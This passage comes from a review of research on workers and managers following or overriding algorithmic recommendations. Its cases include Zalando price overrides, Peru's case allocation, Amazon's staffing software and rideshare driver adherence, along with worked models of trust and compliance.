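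The workers earned $10 and could be rehired at double the rate, depending partly on a score from a human resources specialist. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. For a third group, the specialist saw the same information as for the second, but Almog told these workers that the specialist knew they had a good record on the platform. Every worker knew that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurately the worker would do the same job again with the same AI.

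The last two groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them:

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

When their reliance was visible, workers rejected more good advice and didn't become better at choosing when to switch. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answer, but those answers were no more accurate.

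Almog explains this with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the probability that the AI's answer is right. To be as accurate as possible, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects an evaluator to penalise switching, they will switch only when

p < κ − λ,

where λ is the size of the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. Suppose κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.10. A worker who is 80% sure of their own answer will keep it, although the AI's is more likely to be right, because the small gain in accuracy doesn't make up for looking dependent.

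Workers had some reason to expect a penalty. Almog rehired 135 of them and asked those whose reliance had been visible to score other returning workers. The scorers could earn more if paired with an accurate partner, so they had a financial reason to look only at accuracy. Even so, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which corresponds to a λ of just over a third. A worker who expected this penalty and cared only about the score would switch only when less than about 52% sure of their own answer.

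Almog also looked at what workers feared. After the task, workers chose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when they heard that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. However, the instructions reminded these workers that heavy reliance on the AI might concern future employers, which could have influenced their choice.

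The experiment covers one short image-labelling job, which is unlike most of the work studied in this literature. Telling workers that someone would count their switches may also have led them to think the firm disapproved of switching. But a dashboard of adherence rates could give them the same impression. Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary workplaces, where workers are less sure how their managers will judge them.

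If workers deviate because they worry about how following the algorithm looks, they should follow it less once supervisors can see their adherence, even if the recommendations and workers' skill at choosing which ones to follow stay the same. An employer can test for this by hiding individual adherence rates from supervisors in randomly chosen teams. Reassuring evaluators about workers' records didn't help in Almog's experiment, so the more promising remedy is to judge workers on results and keep their adherence rates out of performance reviews.

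Managers may also do the reverse and penalise workers who override. In the model, λ is then negative, and workers follow recommendations even when they are more confident in their own answer. Accuracy again falls, but the adherence rate rises, so the problem is easy to miss.

### Causes, signs, tests and remedies

A single deviation can have several causes. A courier who skips a distant stop at rush hour may be short of time and also dislike long drives. Any one remedy is therefore likely to remove only some of the deviations, as the larger boxes did at Alibaba.

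| Cause | Sign in the data | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Different workers deviate on the same cases and get better results | Give the system the missing information, or block some overrides at random | Improve the data; let workers report what the system lacks |
| Effort | Deviations rise with the number of steps, even when recommendations are equally good | Reduce the work for random cases without changing the advice | Simplify the recommendation; count labour as a cost |
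| Habit and task preference | Deviations depend on what else is available; workers favour quick, near or familiar tasks | Use chance differences between queues, or interrupt the habit for a time | Group similar tasks in advance; avoid long early legs; review pay |
| Time pressure | The same worker responds differently at busy and quiet times | Vary staffing or workload at random | Add staff; make good advice quick to follow; allow time to check weak cases |
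| Concern about appearances | Adherence changes when supervisors can see it, but selection does not improve | Hide individual adherence rates in random teams | Judge results, and keep adherence rates out of reviews |

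## Deciding who has the last word

When a worker and a system disagree, the organisation needs a rule about whose decision takes effect. The organisation can let workers override freely, ask them for a reason, limit how often or how far they deviate, or enforce the recommendation, in which case the recommendation becomes an assignment. To choose well, it needs to know whether its workers' overrides lead to better results than the recommendations they replace.

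### Testing overrides by blocking some of them

Comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones is misleading, as it was for the awkward packages described earlier. Suppose a retailer's software recommends prices for 1,000 products. A manager accepts 800 of them and changes 200, mostly for products that are already selling badly. Products with accepted prices earn an average of €50 a week and those with changed prices earn €30, so overriding seems to cost €20 per product per week.

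For a fair comparison, the retailer can let the manager propose all 200 changes and then block a random half of them. The manager thought every one of these products needed a different price, so apart from the price itself, the two halves differ only by chance. The results might look like this:

| Average weekly profit per product | Retailer allows the change | Retailer blocks it | Effect of the override |
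|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 products | €30 | €25 | +€5 |
| 100 new products | €40 | €24 | +€16 |
| 100 older products | €20 | €26 | −€6 |

The overrides add an average of €5 each, although they seemed to cost €20. Compared with blocking every change, allowing all 200 earns the retailer an extra €1,000 a week, and allowing only those to new products earns it an extra €1,600.

A real test would need more products. If weekly profit typically varies by €40 from one product to the next, two groups of 100 could easily differ by €5 through luck. The retailer would need about 1,000 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a €5 effect. It should also decide in advance which types of product to compare, because splitting the data in enough ways will eventually produce a difference by chance.

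People who know that the company will block some of their proposals may stop making them, or ask for a bigger change than they want. No employer should block overrides at random where a bad recommendation could injure someone.

### Price overrides in retail

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments of this kind at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger one. They may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they must propose the same discount for every country. At the time of the experiments, their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

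The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, Zalando included only the less promising half of the overrides. It ranked them by comparing the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. It then blocked a randomly chosen part of this half without telling the category managers.

The first experiment could not show whether overrides help in general, so the second covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. In the treatment group, Zalando blocked every override, whatever its rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers wanted to change.

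| What Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all overrides | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32.1% |

In the second experiment, blocking all of the managers' overrides had no clear effect on profit on average, but blocking the higher-ranked ones cut profit on those products by about a third.

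The 237% increase in the first experiment looks so large partly because it starts from a small base. With the overrides in place, one half of the products averaged a loss and the other half averaged a profit. The benefit of blocking lower-ranked overrides may really have been smaller in the second experiment. Huelden and colleagues think that experiment had too little data to detect the benefit, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the margin of error around the 10.5% is only about 19 percentage points either way.

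Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking the overrides that rank low and keeping the rest. But the ranking comes from the company's own forecasts, so it can't reflect a trend that a manager has noticed but the forecasts don't include. Zalando could check for this by letting a few low-ranked overrides through at random and seeing how they perform.

Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retail. Category managers sometimes discount products to clear excess stock, and blocking those discounts left more of it unsold. If Zalando later had to sell that stock at even lower prices, the experiments make blocking look more profitable than it was.

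Random blocking tests the overrides that people already propose, but an employer deciding whether to grant or withdraw the right to override can vary the right itself. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied how giving merchants this right affects profit at a retailer of car spare parts. Such experiments may need to run for months. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports on a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers began to use this freedom only after two months, so a trial as short as Zalando's would have found no effect. They then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs.

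### Who should allocate the work?

Scheduling software typically forecasts demand and then plans enough staff to meet it, and managers can override either step. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) deals with both. The two kinds of override need different checks. If a manager raises Saturday's forecast from 400 customers to 500 and 480 come, the employer can see, without blocking any overrides, that the manager's figure was closer. If the manager accepts the forecast but adds two people to the shift, nobody can see how the shift would have gone without them. To find out whether such additions help, the employer would have to block some of them at random.

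In an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León tested an algorithm that replaced managers' decisions about who would handle which case. The agency had a large backlog in 2023 and was hiring dozens of temporary analysts. The algorithm divided the cases in each economic sector evenly and at random among the analysts, selected the ones each analyst should have time for, and scheduled them. It did this 100 times, and the agency used the schedule expected to complete the most cases by the end of the year.

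Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly chose which analysts would receive the algorithm's lists. The algorithm also made lists for the other analysts, but the agency erased these and asked managers to distribute the cases, so both groups' cases came from the same pool. The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases, which the researchers followed from August to December 2023.

By the end of December, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. Adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts reduced the gap to 5 percentage points, or about 42 of the 833 cases on the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León had preregistered the opposite prediction. If the algorithm made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Fines and appeals were similar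 in both groups, and there was no sign that analysts sacrificed quality to finish the managers' cases faster.

From daily contact, the managers had some idea of which analysts wrote well, which knew the sector and which were reliable under time pressure, none of which was in the agency's data. They seem to have used this knowledge, since experienced analysts in the managers' group were about 15 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to receive a complex case, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. Nearly all of the loss came from complex cases. The algorithm lowered timely completion by about 9.5 points for these and by less than one point for the others, although this difference is only weakly significant.

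The agency also had some of the information that the managers used. It had records of analysts' experience, so it could have designed the algorithm to give complex cases to experienced people, although this would have been harder because it had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm. But experience had no clear effect of its own on timely completion, so it may partly be a proxy for what only the managers knew.

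The experiment may make the managers look better than they are. They did not have to handle the other analysts, so they could give more thought to each remaining one. The agency also cancelled some lists before the start, more in the managers' group (7 of 46) than in the algorithm's group (2 of 58).

Suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore, raised timely completion by about 4 points, but this result is also only weakly significant. The gain appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned, though the difference from other cases could be due to chance. Analysts may also have prioritized dated cases and delayed undated ones. If so, putting a date on every case would help less than the experiment suggests.

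Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test a system in which the algorithm drafts the lists and managers amend them, but they call for experiments on one. A manager could, for example, swap a complex case on a newcomer's list for a simple one on a veteran's. This would keep the number of cases equal and restore some of the matching between cases and workers that the algorithm lost.

### Amazon's staffing software

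Amazon has considered giving its managers less say, according to internal documents and Slack messages that Business Insider reported on in June and July 2026. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of the June report by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. About every three minutes, the tool rechecks staffing across a warehouse and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

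By July, as described earlier, some managers were overriding the software and asking for its controls to be shut off. The Chinese technology site IT之家's detailed account of the July report, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), includes the managers' reasons. Some said the software cut staff after a brief dip in package volume. Others said it stopped them from reassigning idle workers, or that workers couldn't receive new tasks while systems synchronised. One complained that the automatic moves left packages circulating through the building when they should have gone through the first time.

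Another manager asked whether the software accounted for the fact that a tall, heavily built worker would be much better at one physical task than a small 67-year-old colleague. This kind of knowledge seems to have mattered in Peru, where the algorithm also treated analysts as interchangeable.

Some managers overrode recommendations to keep people in their own areas and protect productivity there, not because they had better information. Amazon's documents also mention overstaffing and edits to time records that hid hours. A manager responsible for one area has a reason to refuse to give up workers even if moving them would help the whole warehouse.

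According to Amazon's documents, manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. The company planned to track overrides more closely and to limit how far managers could depart from the software's figures. It also listed fewer manual interventions among its measures of success for 2026. A planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) describes "hard enforcement" as "the end goal for 2026."

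Soon after an early test of enforcement began, a warehouse manager asked for it to stop immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July story was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions while the software only gave them better information. It added that the complaints came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback and did not reflect the current state of the technology. It also said that some of the quotations came from an early planning document. BGR's later summary still described the stricter controls as a plan.

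None of this shows whether the managers' overrides helped. To find out, Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare them with shifts where managers were free to override. It would have to measure the whole warehouse's output, because a manager who holds on to spare workers may improve one area while slowing another.

### Can anyone judge the software while people override it?

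One of the Amazon documents argued that nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The argument has some merit. Suppose software recommends 100 staff moves, and managers carry out 60 and refuse 40. Of the 60, 54 go well, so the software appears to be right 90% of the time. But if only 16 of the 40 refused moves would have gone well, the true figure is 70%. The managers have made the software look better than it is by refusing most of its bad recommendations. If they had mainly refused good moves, they would have made it look worse.

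Enforcing all 100 moves would reveal the true success rate, but the company could also estimate it by overruling a random quarter of the refusals. The warehouse would then carry out 10 of the 40 refused moves, and about four would go well. This would suggest that 40% of all refused moves would have gone well, which gives the same 70% overall. Ten moves are far too few to rely on, but a large company could collect hundreds in a few weeks. For every 100 recommendations, full enforcement would add 24 bad moves to the six that managers had already let through, while random overruling would add about six.

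Full enforcement also deprives engineers of information. When managers keep refusing to release staff after brief dips in volume, engineers learn that the software may be overreacting. With enforcement, engineers would see only that some shifts went badly and would have to work out why. They could still ask managers to record what they would have done, but managers have little reason to do this carefully when their answers won't change anything.

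For the same reason, the number of manual interventions is a poor measure of success. It falls when the software improves, but also when the company stops managers from intervening. Amazon should use it only where managers remain free to override the software, and should check it against the number of packages the warehouse handles per hour of work.

### Choosing an override rule

The experiments give the most support to blocking selected overrides and the least to enforcing every recommendation. Researchers have tested some common rules much less than others.

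| Rule | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Peru's managers got more cases finished on time than the algorithm; Zalando's higher-ranked overrides raised profit | Zalando's lower-ranked overrides hurt profit in the first experiment; most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it |
| Override with a reason | No direct test here, but Amazon's managers named specific faults | Takes time and may discourage good overrides |
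| Limit on size or number | No direct test here | Some of the best overrides may be large |
| Blocking overrides that a forecast ranks low | Large gain in Zalando's first experiment | Small and uncertain gain in the second |
| Enforcement of every recommendation | Prevents harmful overrides | No clear gain in profit at Zalando; fewer cases finished on time in Peru |

The two experiments in the last row removed human decisions in different ways. At Zalando, the algorithm's price stayed in place, while in Peru an algorithm took over a task that managers had done themselves. In both cases, the people involved knew things the system did not, as the Alibaba packers sometimes did.

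Asking for a reason is most useful when the organisation suspects that its data are incomplete. The organisation should let the override take effect first and ask afterwards. A manager with packages piling up will not stop to fill in a form, so the Amazon manager who promised to explain later was making a sensible request. Someone also has to read the reasons and compare them with results. Otherwise workers will learn which reason attracts the fewest questions and give that one every time.

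Limiting the size of overrides can block good decisions, because the largest overrides can be the best informed. If the system lists a kettle at half its real size, for example, the packer needs a much bigger box. Zalando limits its algorithm, for instance by capping how much a price can change from one week to the next. Huelden and colleagues believe that some overrides were profitable because managers could go beyond such limits. Where a large mistake would be expensive, a company could ask a second person to approve large overrides instead of forbidding them.

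Limiting the number of overrides helps only if people choose well which ones to make. Suppose the retailer in the earlier example allows the manager 100 changes instead of 200. If the manager uses them all on new products, the changes add €1,600 a week. If the manager picks at random, they add about €500, half as much as with no limit. If the manager uses them all on older products, they lose €600.

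Enforcing an algorithm's recommendations makes most sense for types of cases where randomly blocking overrides has already shown that overrides do harm. Even then, people need a way to stop the system when it goes badly wrong. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes pricing algorithms that put a $23 million price on a textbook and priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. Some decisions about people also carry a legal right to human review, which an employer can't remove by disabling overrides.

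If an organisation does not yet know how good its workers' overrides are, it could start by allowing most of them and blocking a small random share where that is safe. It could then restrict overrides only for the types of case where they prove harmful. It should still let a few of the restricted overrides through at random, because a software update or a change in the work can make a harmful kind of override useful.

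## Recommending to workers who will sometimes deviate

An organisation that lets workers override a system can expect some overrides and plan its recommendations around them. Most systems instead recommend the plan that would be best if the worker followed every step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that such a plan can leave a worker who sometimes deviates worse off than no recommendation at all.

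### Plans that fail when half-finished

Suppose a driver who follows their own habits stays in town and earns $10 in the next hour. The app suggests driving to the airport and then waiting in the queue there. A driver who does both earns $16. A driver who goes to the airport but soon gives up on the queue earns nothing, because they spend the hour driving an empty car.

If the driver follows each step with probability θ, their expected earnings are

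(1 − θ) × 10 + θ × [θ × 16 + (1 − θ) × 0] = 10 − 10θ + 16θ².

This is more than $10 only when θ exceeds 0.625.

| Probability of following each step | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 |
| 0.3 | $8.44 |
| 0.5 | $9.00 |
| 0.625 | $10.00 |
| 0.8 | $12.24 |
| 1 | $16.00 |

Raising adherence from 0 to 0.3 makes the driver poorer, because the driver often goes to the airport but seldom completes the wait. Adherence this low does occur. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite Kesavan and Kushwaha's field experiment, in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations.

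If a driver goes to the airport with probability a and, once there, stays in the queue with probability b, expected earnings are 10 + a × (16b − 10). Whether the plan beats the baseline therefore depends only on b. A platform should find out how many of the drivers who start the plan finish it before persuading more drivers to start.

The general model applies the same idea to any series of decisions in which each choice affects the situation the worker faces next. At every decision,

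what the worker does = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ between 0 and 1, there are jobs in which the plan for a perfectly obedient worker does arbitrarily worse than the baseline. In the airport example, if leaving the queue early cost the driver more than $104, perhaps through a fine, the plan would do worse than the baseline even at 95% adherence.

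Their remedy is to recommend whatever gives the best result after allowing for deviations. Suppose the app could also send the driver to a nearby railway station, where waiting pays $13 and leaving early still pays $9. Expected earnings from this plan are 10 − θ + 4θ². The best recommendation is to carry on as usual if θ is below 0.25, to go to the station if θ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and to go to the airport if θ is above 0.75.

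The example follows a general pattern. As adherence rises, the best recommendation stays the same for a while and then switches, and above some level it is the plan for an obedient worker. If the system adjusts its recommendations this way, the expected result never falls below the baseline and never gets worse as adherence rises. In this model, increasing adherence is safe only if the recommendations change with it.

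Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best recommendation is the same whether workers deviate at random or at the worst possible moments, as long as adherence never falls below θ. They leave open what happens when adherence varies randomly between workers but each worker is consistent. That consistency could affect earnings a lot. Drivers earn an average of $14.20 if 70% of them always follow the airport plan and the rest never do, but $10.84 if every driver follows each step 70% of the time.

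### When ordinary recommendations are good enough

If a worker's choice affects only the case at hand, an organisation can ignore deviations when deciding what to recommend, because they reduce the benefit of the recommendations but don't change which one is best. The same is true in any situation where the worker's baseline policy already gives the best possible result.

Packing seems to fit the first description, since the box for one order has no effect on the next. Yet packing at Alibaba took less time when the system allowed for likely deviations by recommending larger boxes. One explanation is that packing a single order can involve two steps, and a packer who tries the small box and gives up has completed only the first. Another is that packers were more willing to follow a recommendation for a larger box, whereas in the basic model adherence doesn't depend on what the system recommends.

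Grand-Clément and Pauphilet measured the loss from ignoring deviations by simulating a machine that wears out in stages until it breaks down in the eighth. If the operator always follows recommendations, the best plan is to start repairs at the fifth stage. If the operator never repairs the machine when deviating, this plan is still the best recommendation as long as adherence is at least 88%. At lower levels, it can earn up to 13.3% less than a recommendation that allows for deviations. If the operator's habit is instead to repair the machine once it has broken down, the largest loss is 4.0%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet advise organisations to test how a plan performs at different levels of adherence before using it.

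Deviations can also improve on both the plan and the baseline. Suppose a driver who reaches the airport knows of a nearby hotel where guests pay well, and earns $30 by going there instead of queueing. Expected earnings are then 10 + 20θ − 14θ², which peaks at about $17.14 when θ is around 0.7. The driver gains by following the app to the right part of the city and then using local knowledge to choose the hotel. This is possible only because the plan was not the best one, and a system that learned about the hotel could recommend going there.

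### What workers do instead

The basic model assumes that workers who reject a recommendation do what they would have done without one. But a recommendation can affect what people do even when they deviate from it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a simulation of a driver following another car.

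A driver-assistance system recommends one of five accelerations, each with a loss that depends on speed, distance to the car ahead, and how hard the driver accelerates or brakes. Accelerating gently has the lowest loss, 0.82, compared with 0.89 for holding speed. In one version, the simulated drivers follow 45% of recommendations. When the system recommends accelerating gently, 38.5% brake instead, which has the highest loss. When it recommends holding speed, 38.5% accelerate more strongly, which does little harm.

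The expected loss is therefore 1.02 for recommending gentle acceleration and 0.92 for recommending a steady speed. The system should recommend a steady speed, even though gentle acceleration would be better if the driver did it. At 80% adherence, recommending gentle acceleration is very slightly better.

A rough limit on how often people deviate can be enough to identify the best recommendation. If the simulated drivers follow at least 90% of recommendations, no other recommendation is better than gentle acceleration, whatever the drivers do when they deviate. If they are only guaranteed to follow 80%, three of the five recommendations could be best, and the system needs data on how drivers deviate to choose among them. Ma and colleagues made up the drivers' responses, so their figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real drivers.

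### Sending enough drivers to a zone

For a fleet, a platform has to consider how many drivers will arrive as well as what each one does. Brar and colleagues do this with a general form of the arrival formula given earlier, which covers every zone:

adherence × recommendation + (1 − adherence) × own preference.

Here, "recommendation" is 1 for the zone the app suggests and 0 for every other zone. The driver in the earlier example goes to the suggested zone 68% of the time. If the app suggested another zone instead, the driver would still go to the original one 8% of the time.

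The aim is to minimise the expected gap between the number of drivers and the number of passengers in each zone, counting an extra driver as equal to a missing one. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of drivers who might arrive, and 30 drivers already have more than a billion combinations. Brar and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit:

expected gap ≤ expected distance between demand and average supply + standard deviation of supply.

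They reduce this limit in two stages. They first bring average supply as close as possible to median demand, the number that demand is about equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Then, among the plans with that average supply, they look for the one with the lowest variance. Each driver adds p × (1 − p) to the variance, where p is the driver's probability of arriving, so a driver who is equally likely to come or not adds the most.

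For example, suppose a zone needs exactly six drivers and none would go there without a suggestion.

| | Adherence of 0.5 | Adherence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions sent | 12 | 7 |
| Average number of arrivals | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Variance of arrivals | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| Chance of at least two drivers too many or too few | 39% | 3% |

Sending more suggestions makes up for low adherence on average, but the number of drivers who arrive is much less predictable. If the platform has both reliable and unreliable drivers nearby, it should fill the zone with the reliable ones where it can.

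The method reduces an upper limit on the gap rather than the gap itself, so its answer can be slightly off. With an adherence of 0.9, the average is closer to six with seven suggestions than with six, but the expected gap is larger (0.66 drivers instead of 0.60).

The method also assumes that drivers decide independently. If all 12 drivers in the first column copied whichever colleague moved first, either 12 or none would arrive. The average would still be six, but the platform would always have six drivers too many or too few. Liu and colleagues found that drivers imitate one another, so the real variance is probably higher than the formula gives.

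### The New York taxi simulation

Brar and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a simulation of 3,000 taxis in Manhattan. They trained models of demand, travel times and drivers' preferences on New York taxi records from January to June 2010 and tested them on records from July. Every five minutes, each idle driver received one suggestion. The table compares the number of requests served with recommendations to the number served by a fleet that received none.

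| Method | Extra requests, adherence fixed | Extra requests, adherence changing |
|---|---|---|
| Random zones | −7,674 | −6,481 |
| Always the busiest zones | −33,615 | 2,073 |
| In proportion to demand | 106,192 | 116,662 |
| Matching that allows for compliance | 107,980 | 130,959 |
| Busy zones, with a limit on oversupply | 148,253 | 160,148 |
| New method without the variance stage | 183,246 | 194,316 |
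| New method | 188,977 | 202,947 |

The paper's headline figure, a 26.72% improvement in served demand, compares the last number in the table with the 160,148 extra requests of the best existing method. Both numbers count only the requests served beyond those the fleet would serve without recommendations, so the percentage improvement in total requests is smaller. If the fleet served a million requests without recommendations, for instance, the new method would serve 3.7% more requests in total than the best existing one.

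Most of the advantage comes from accounting for deviations when calculating average supply. When adherence could change, this added about 34,000 requests to the best existing method's total, and the variance stage added another 8,600. Building trust seems to contribute little to the lead, which was 27.5% when adherence stayed fixed and 26.7% when it could change. Other methods also gained as adherence rose with good suggestions.

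The main weakness is that the simulation assumes how drivers behave. Their starting levels of adherence come from the survey of Didi drivers in China, not from New York taxi drivers. Adherence then changes by the same Beta rule that the method uses for planning. A real platform's model of its drivers would be partly wrong, and the simulation does not show how much of the gain would remain in that case.

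### When more recommendations reduce adherence

The fleet method plans for the next five minutes. In *Mean-Field Control of Adherence in Participation-Coupled Vehicle Rebalancing Systems*, Brar, Su and colleagues (2026) study how recommendations can reduce drivers' trust over the long run. If the platform sends suggestions to more drivers, more of them compete for the same passengers, so each is less likely to find one and trusts the next suggestion less. Their "mean-field" analysis replaces individual drivers with the average driver.

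Let x be average adherence, p the probability that a driver takes part by their own choice, and u the probability that the platform recommends taking part. Then

share of drivers taking part = (1 − x) × p + x × u.

Adherence eventually settles at the share of participating drivers who find a passenger. One of the paper's simulations has 100 drivers, an average of 50 requests per period, and a p of 30%. Solving the equations with these numbers gives the following results.

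| Drivers who receive a recommendation | Long-run adherence | Drivers taking part | Passengers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 95% | 49 | 46 |
| 60% | 87% | 56 | 49 |
| 100% | 66% | 76 | 50 |

Sending recommendations to 100% of drivers instead of 60% brings out 20 more drivers, but only one more passenger is served and adherence falls by 21 percentage points. Brar and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, no constant level of recommendation gives both the highest adherence and the most passengers served. They suggest setting a minimum for adherence and then recommending as much as that minimum allows. With a minimum of 90%, the platform in this example would send recommendations to about 56% of drivers and serve 48 passengers.

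A platform may also want to keep drivers away from a crowded zone, and the outcome can then depend on whether drivers trust it early on. In another of the paper's examples, 50 drivers each have a 90% chance of going to a zone with ten requests, but the platform recommends it to only 5% of them. If drivers trust the platform, most stay away, the few who come find passengers, and adherence remains close to 100%. If they start out distrustful, they crowd into the zone and mostly fail, and adherence settles at about 31%. In the model, drivers blame the platform for these failures even when they went against its recommendation, though real drivers might not.

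### Learning what works without losing trust

So far we have assumed that the platform knows which plans are good, but it often has to find out by trying them. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to try each one often enough to find the best. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, uses past results to calculate the highest plausible reward for each option, then picks the option for which this is highest. It therefore tries unfamiliar options often at first.

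This can go wrong when the learner only recommends and a person decides. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, study a worker who follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise chooses for themselves. As in the Beta model, trust is α ÷ (α + β), with α and β both starting at 1, but here it depends on what the system recommends and not on how the recommendation turns out. Each recommendation from the worker's trusted set, the options they consider reasonable, adds 1 to α, and each one from outside it adds 1 to β.

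Suppose there are ten options and the worker trusts two of them. A learner that recommends each option ten times makes 20 trusted recommendations and 80 others, so trust falls to 21 ÷ 102, or 0.21. Bringing it back to 0.80 would take 303 trusted recommendations in a row.

Cai and Zhang prove that standard UCB can lose control in this way. It recommends options outside the trusted set so often early on that trust falls almost to zero, and the worker permanently returns to their own choices, whether or not the algorithm has identified the best option by then. The total loss, compared with always taking the best option, grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions. With a good algorithm and an obedient worker, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many decisions lead to about ten times the loss.

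Their remedy has two stages:

1. The learner recommends each option many times in a row and checks whether adherence rises or falls. If it rises, the option is probably in the trusted set.
2. The learner discards the other options and runs UCB on the trusted ones. Every recommendation now raises trust, so the worker follows more and more of them.

In the long run, this method's loss also grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so distrust mainly slows learning at the start. But the first stage, as Cai and Zhang specify it, can take up most of the planned decisions, about 56,000 of 100,000 with three options and about 9.7 million of ten million with ten options. Drivers wouldn't tolerate that, so a workplace would need a faster way to find out what workers trust, such as asking them.

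In a simulation with ten options, the trust-aware method did about as well as standard UCB with a fully obedient worker, while standard UCB with a distrustful worker kept accumulating losses. But the simulated worker trusted the two best options and chose between them at random, which earned 95% of the maximum reward, so losing this worker's trust completely would reduce the reward by only 5% of the maximum per decision. The reduction would be larger for a worker with worse habits, provided that the options they trusted still included the best one.

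### Rest breaks for construction workers

Too many recommendations can reduce trust even when each one is harmless. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that monitors construction workers through wearable sensors and prompts them to take breaks. A break reduces the worker's strain by 30% but also lowers productivity somewhat, while continuing to work increases strain by 20%. The worker follows a prompt with a probability equal to their trust.

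Trust then rises or falls by a fixed amount. What counts is whether the worker's strain afterwards is above a personal threshold.

| | Strain above the threshold | Strain below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts a break | Trust rises | Trust falls |
| System stays silent | Trust falls | Trust rises |

Workers lose trust in a system that interrupts them when they feel fine or stays silent when they are struggling, so simply prompting less is not the safest way to keep their trust.

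Mollabagher and colleagues compared a planner that looks two steps ahead with one that plans for the long run using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. For many types of worker, the short-sighted planner avoided recommending breaks at first because they reduced productivity. Strain then built up and trust fell, so workers were less likely to take breaks by the time the planner recommended them. The long-run planner usually recommended breaks to these workers early, which built their trust. It recommended fewer breaks to workers with a high threshold and quickly changing trust, probably because unnecessary recommendations would soon have put them off. The long-run planner often did better overall, but the short-sighted planner did as well or better for some types of worker.

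Under the trust rule, workers can lose trust in the system when they take a recommended break and gain trust when they ignore the recommendation. Suppose a worker has a threshold of 0.20 and a strain of 0.25 when the system prompts a break. If they take it, strain falls to 0.175, which is below the threshold, so they lose trust. If they ignore the prompt, strain rises to 0.30 and they gain trust. Real workers might well give the system credit for a break that helped. Mollabagher and colleagues plan to test the model with workers in a laboratory but have not yet done so.

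### Biased estimates of adherence

All of these methods need an estimate of how workers respond. The log of past recommendations is the obvious source, but it covers only what the old system recommended. Suppose 80% of that system's suggestions were for familiar places, which drivers accepted 90% of the time, and 20% were for unfamiliar places, which they accepted 40% of the time. Average adherence is 80%, and at that rate the airport plan should earn $12.24. But if the airport is unfamiliar, the relevant adherence rate is 40%, and the plan should earn $8.56, less than the driver would make without it.

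A platform can also count a driver's own preference for a zone twice. The driver who accepts 60% of suggestions ends up in the suggested zone 68% of the time. If the platform treats 68% as the adherence rate and then adds the driver's preference again, it will expect the driver to arrive 74% of the time. To get six such drivers, it would send eight suggestions, but only 5.4 drivers would arrive on average.

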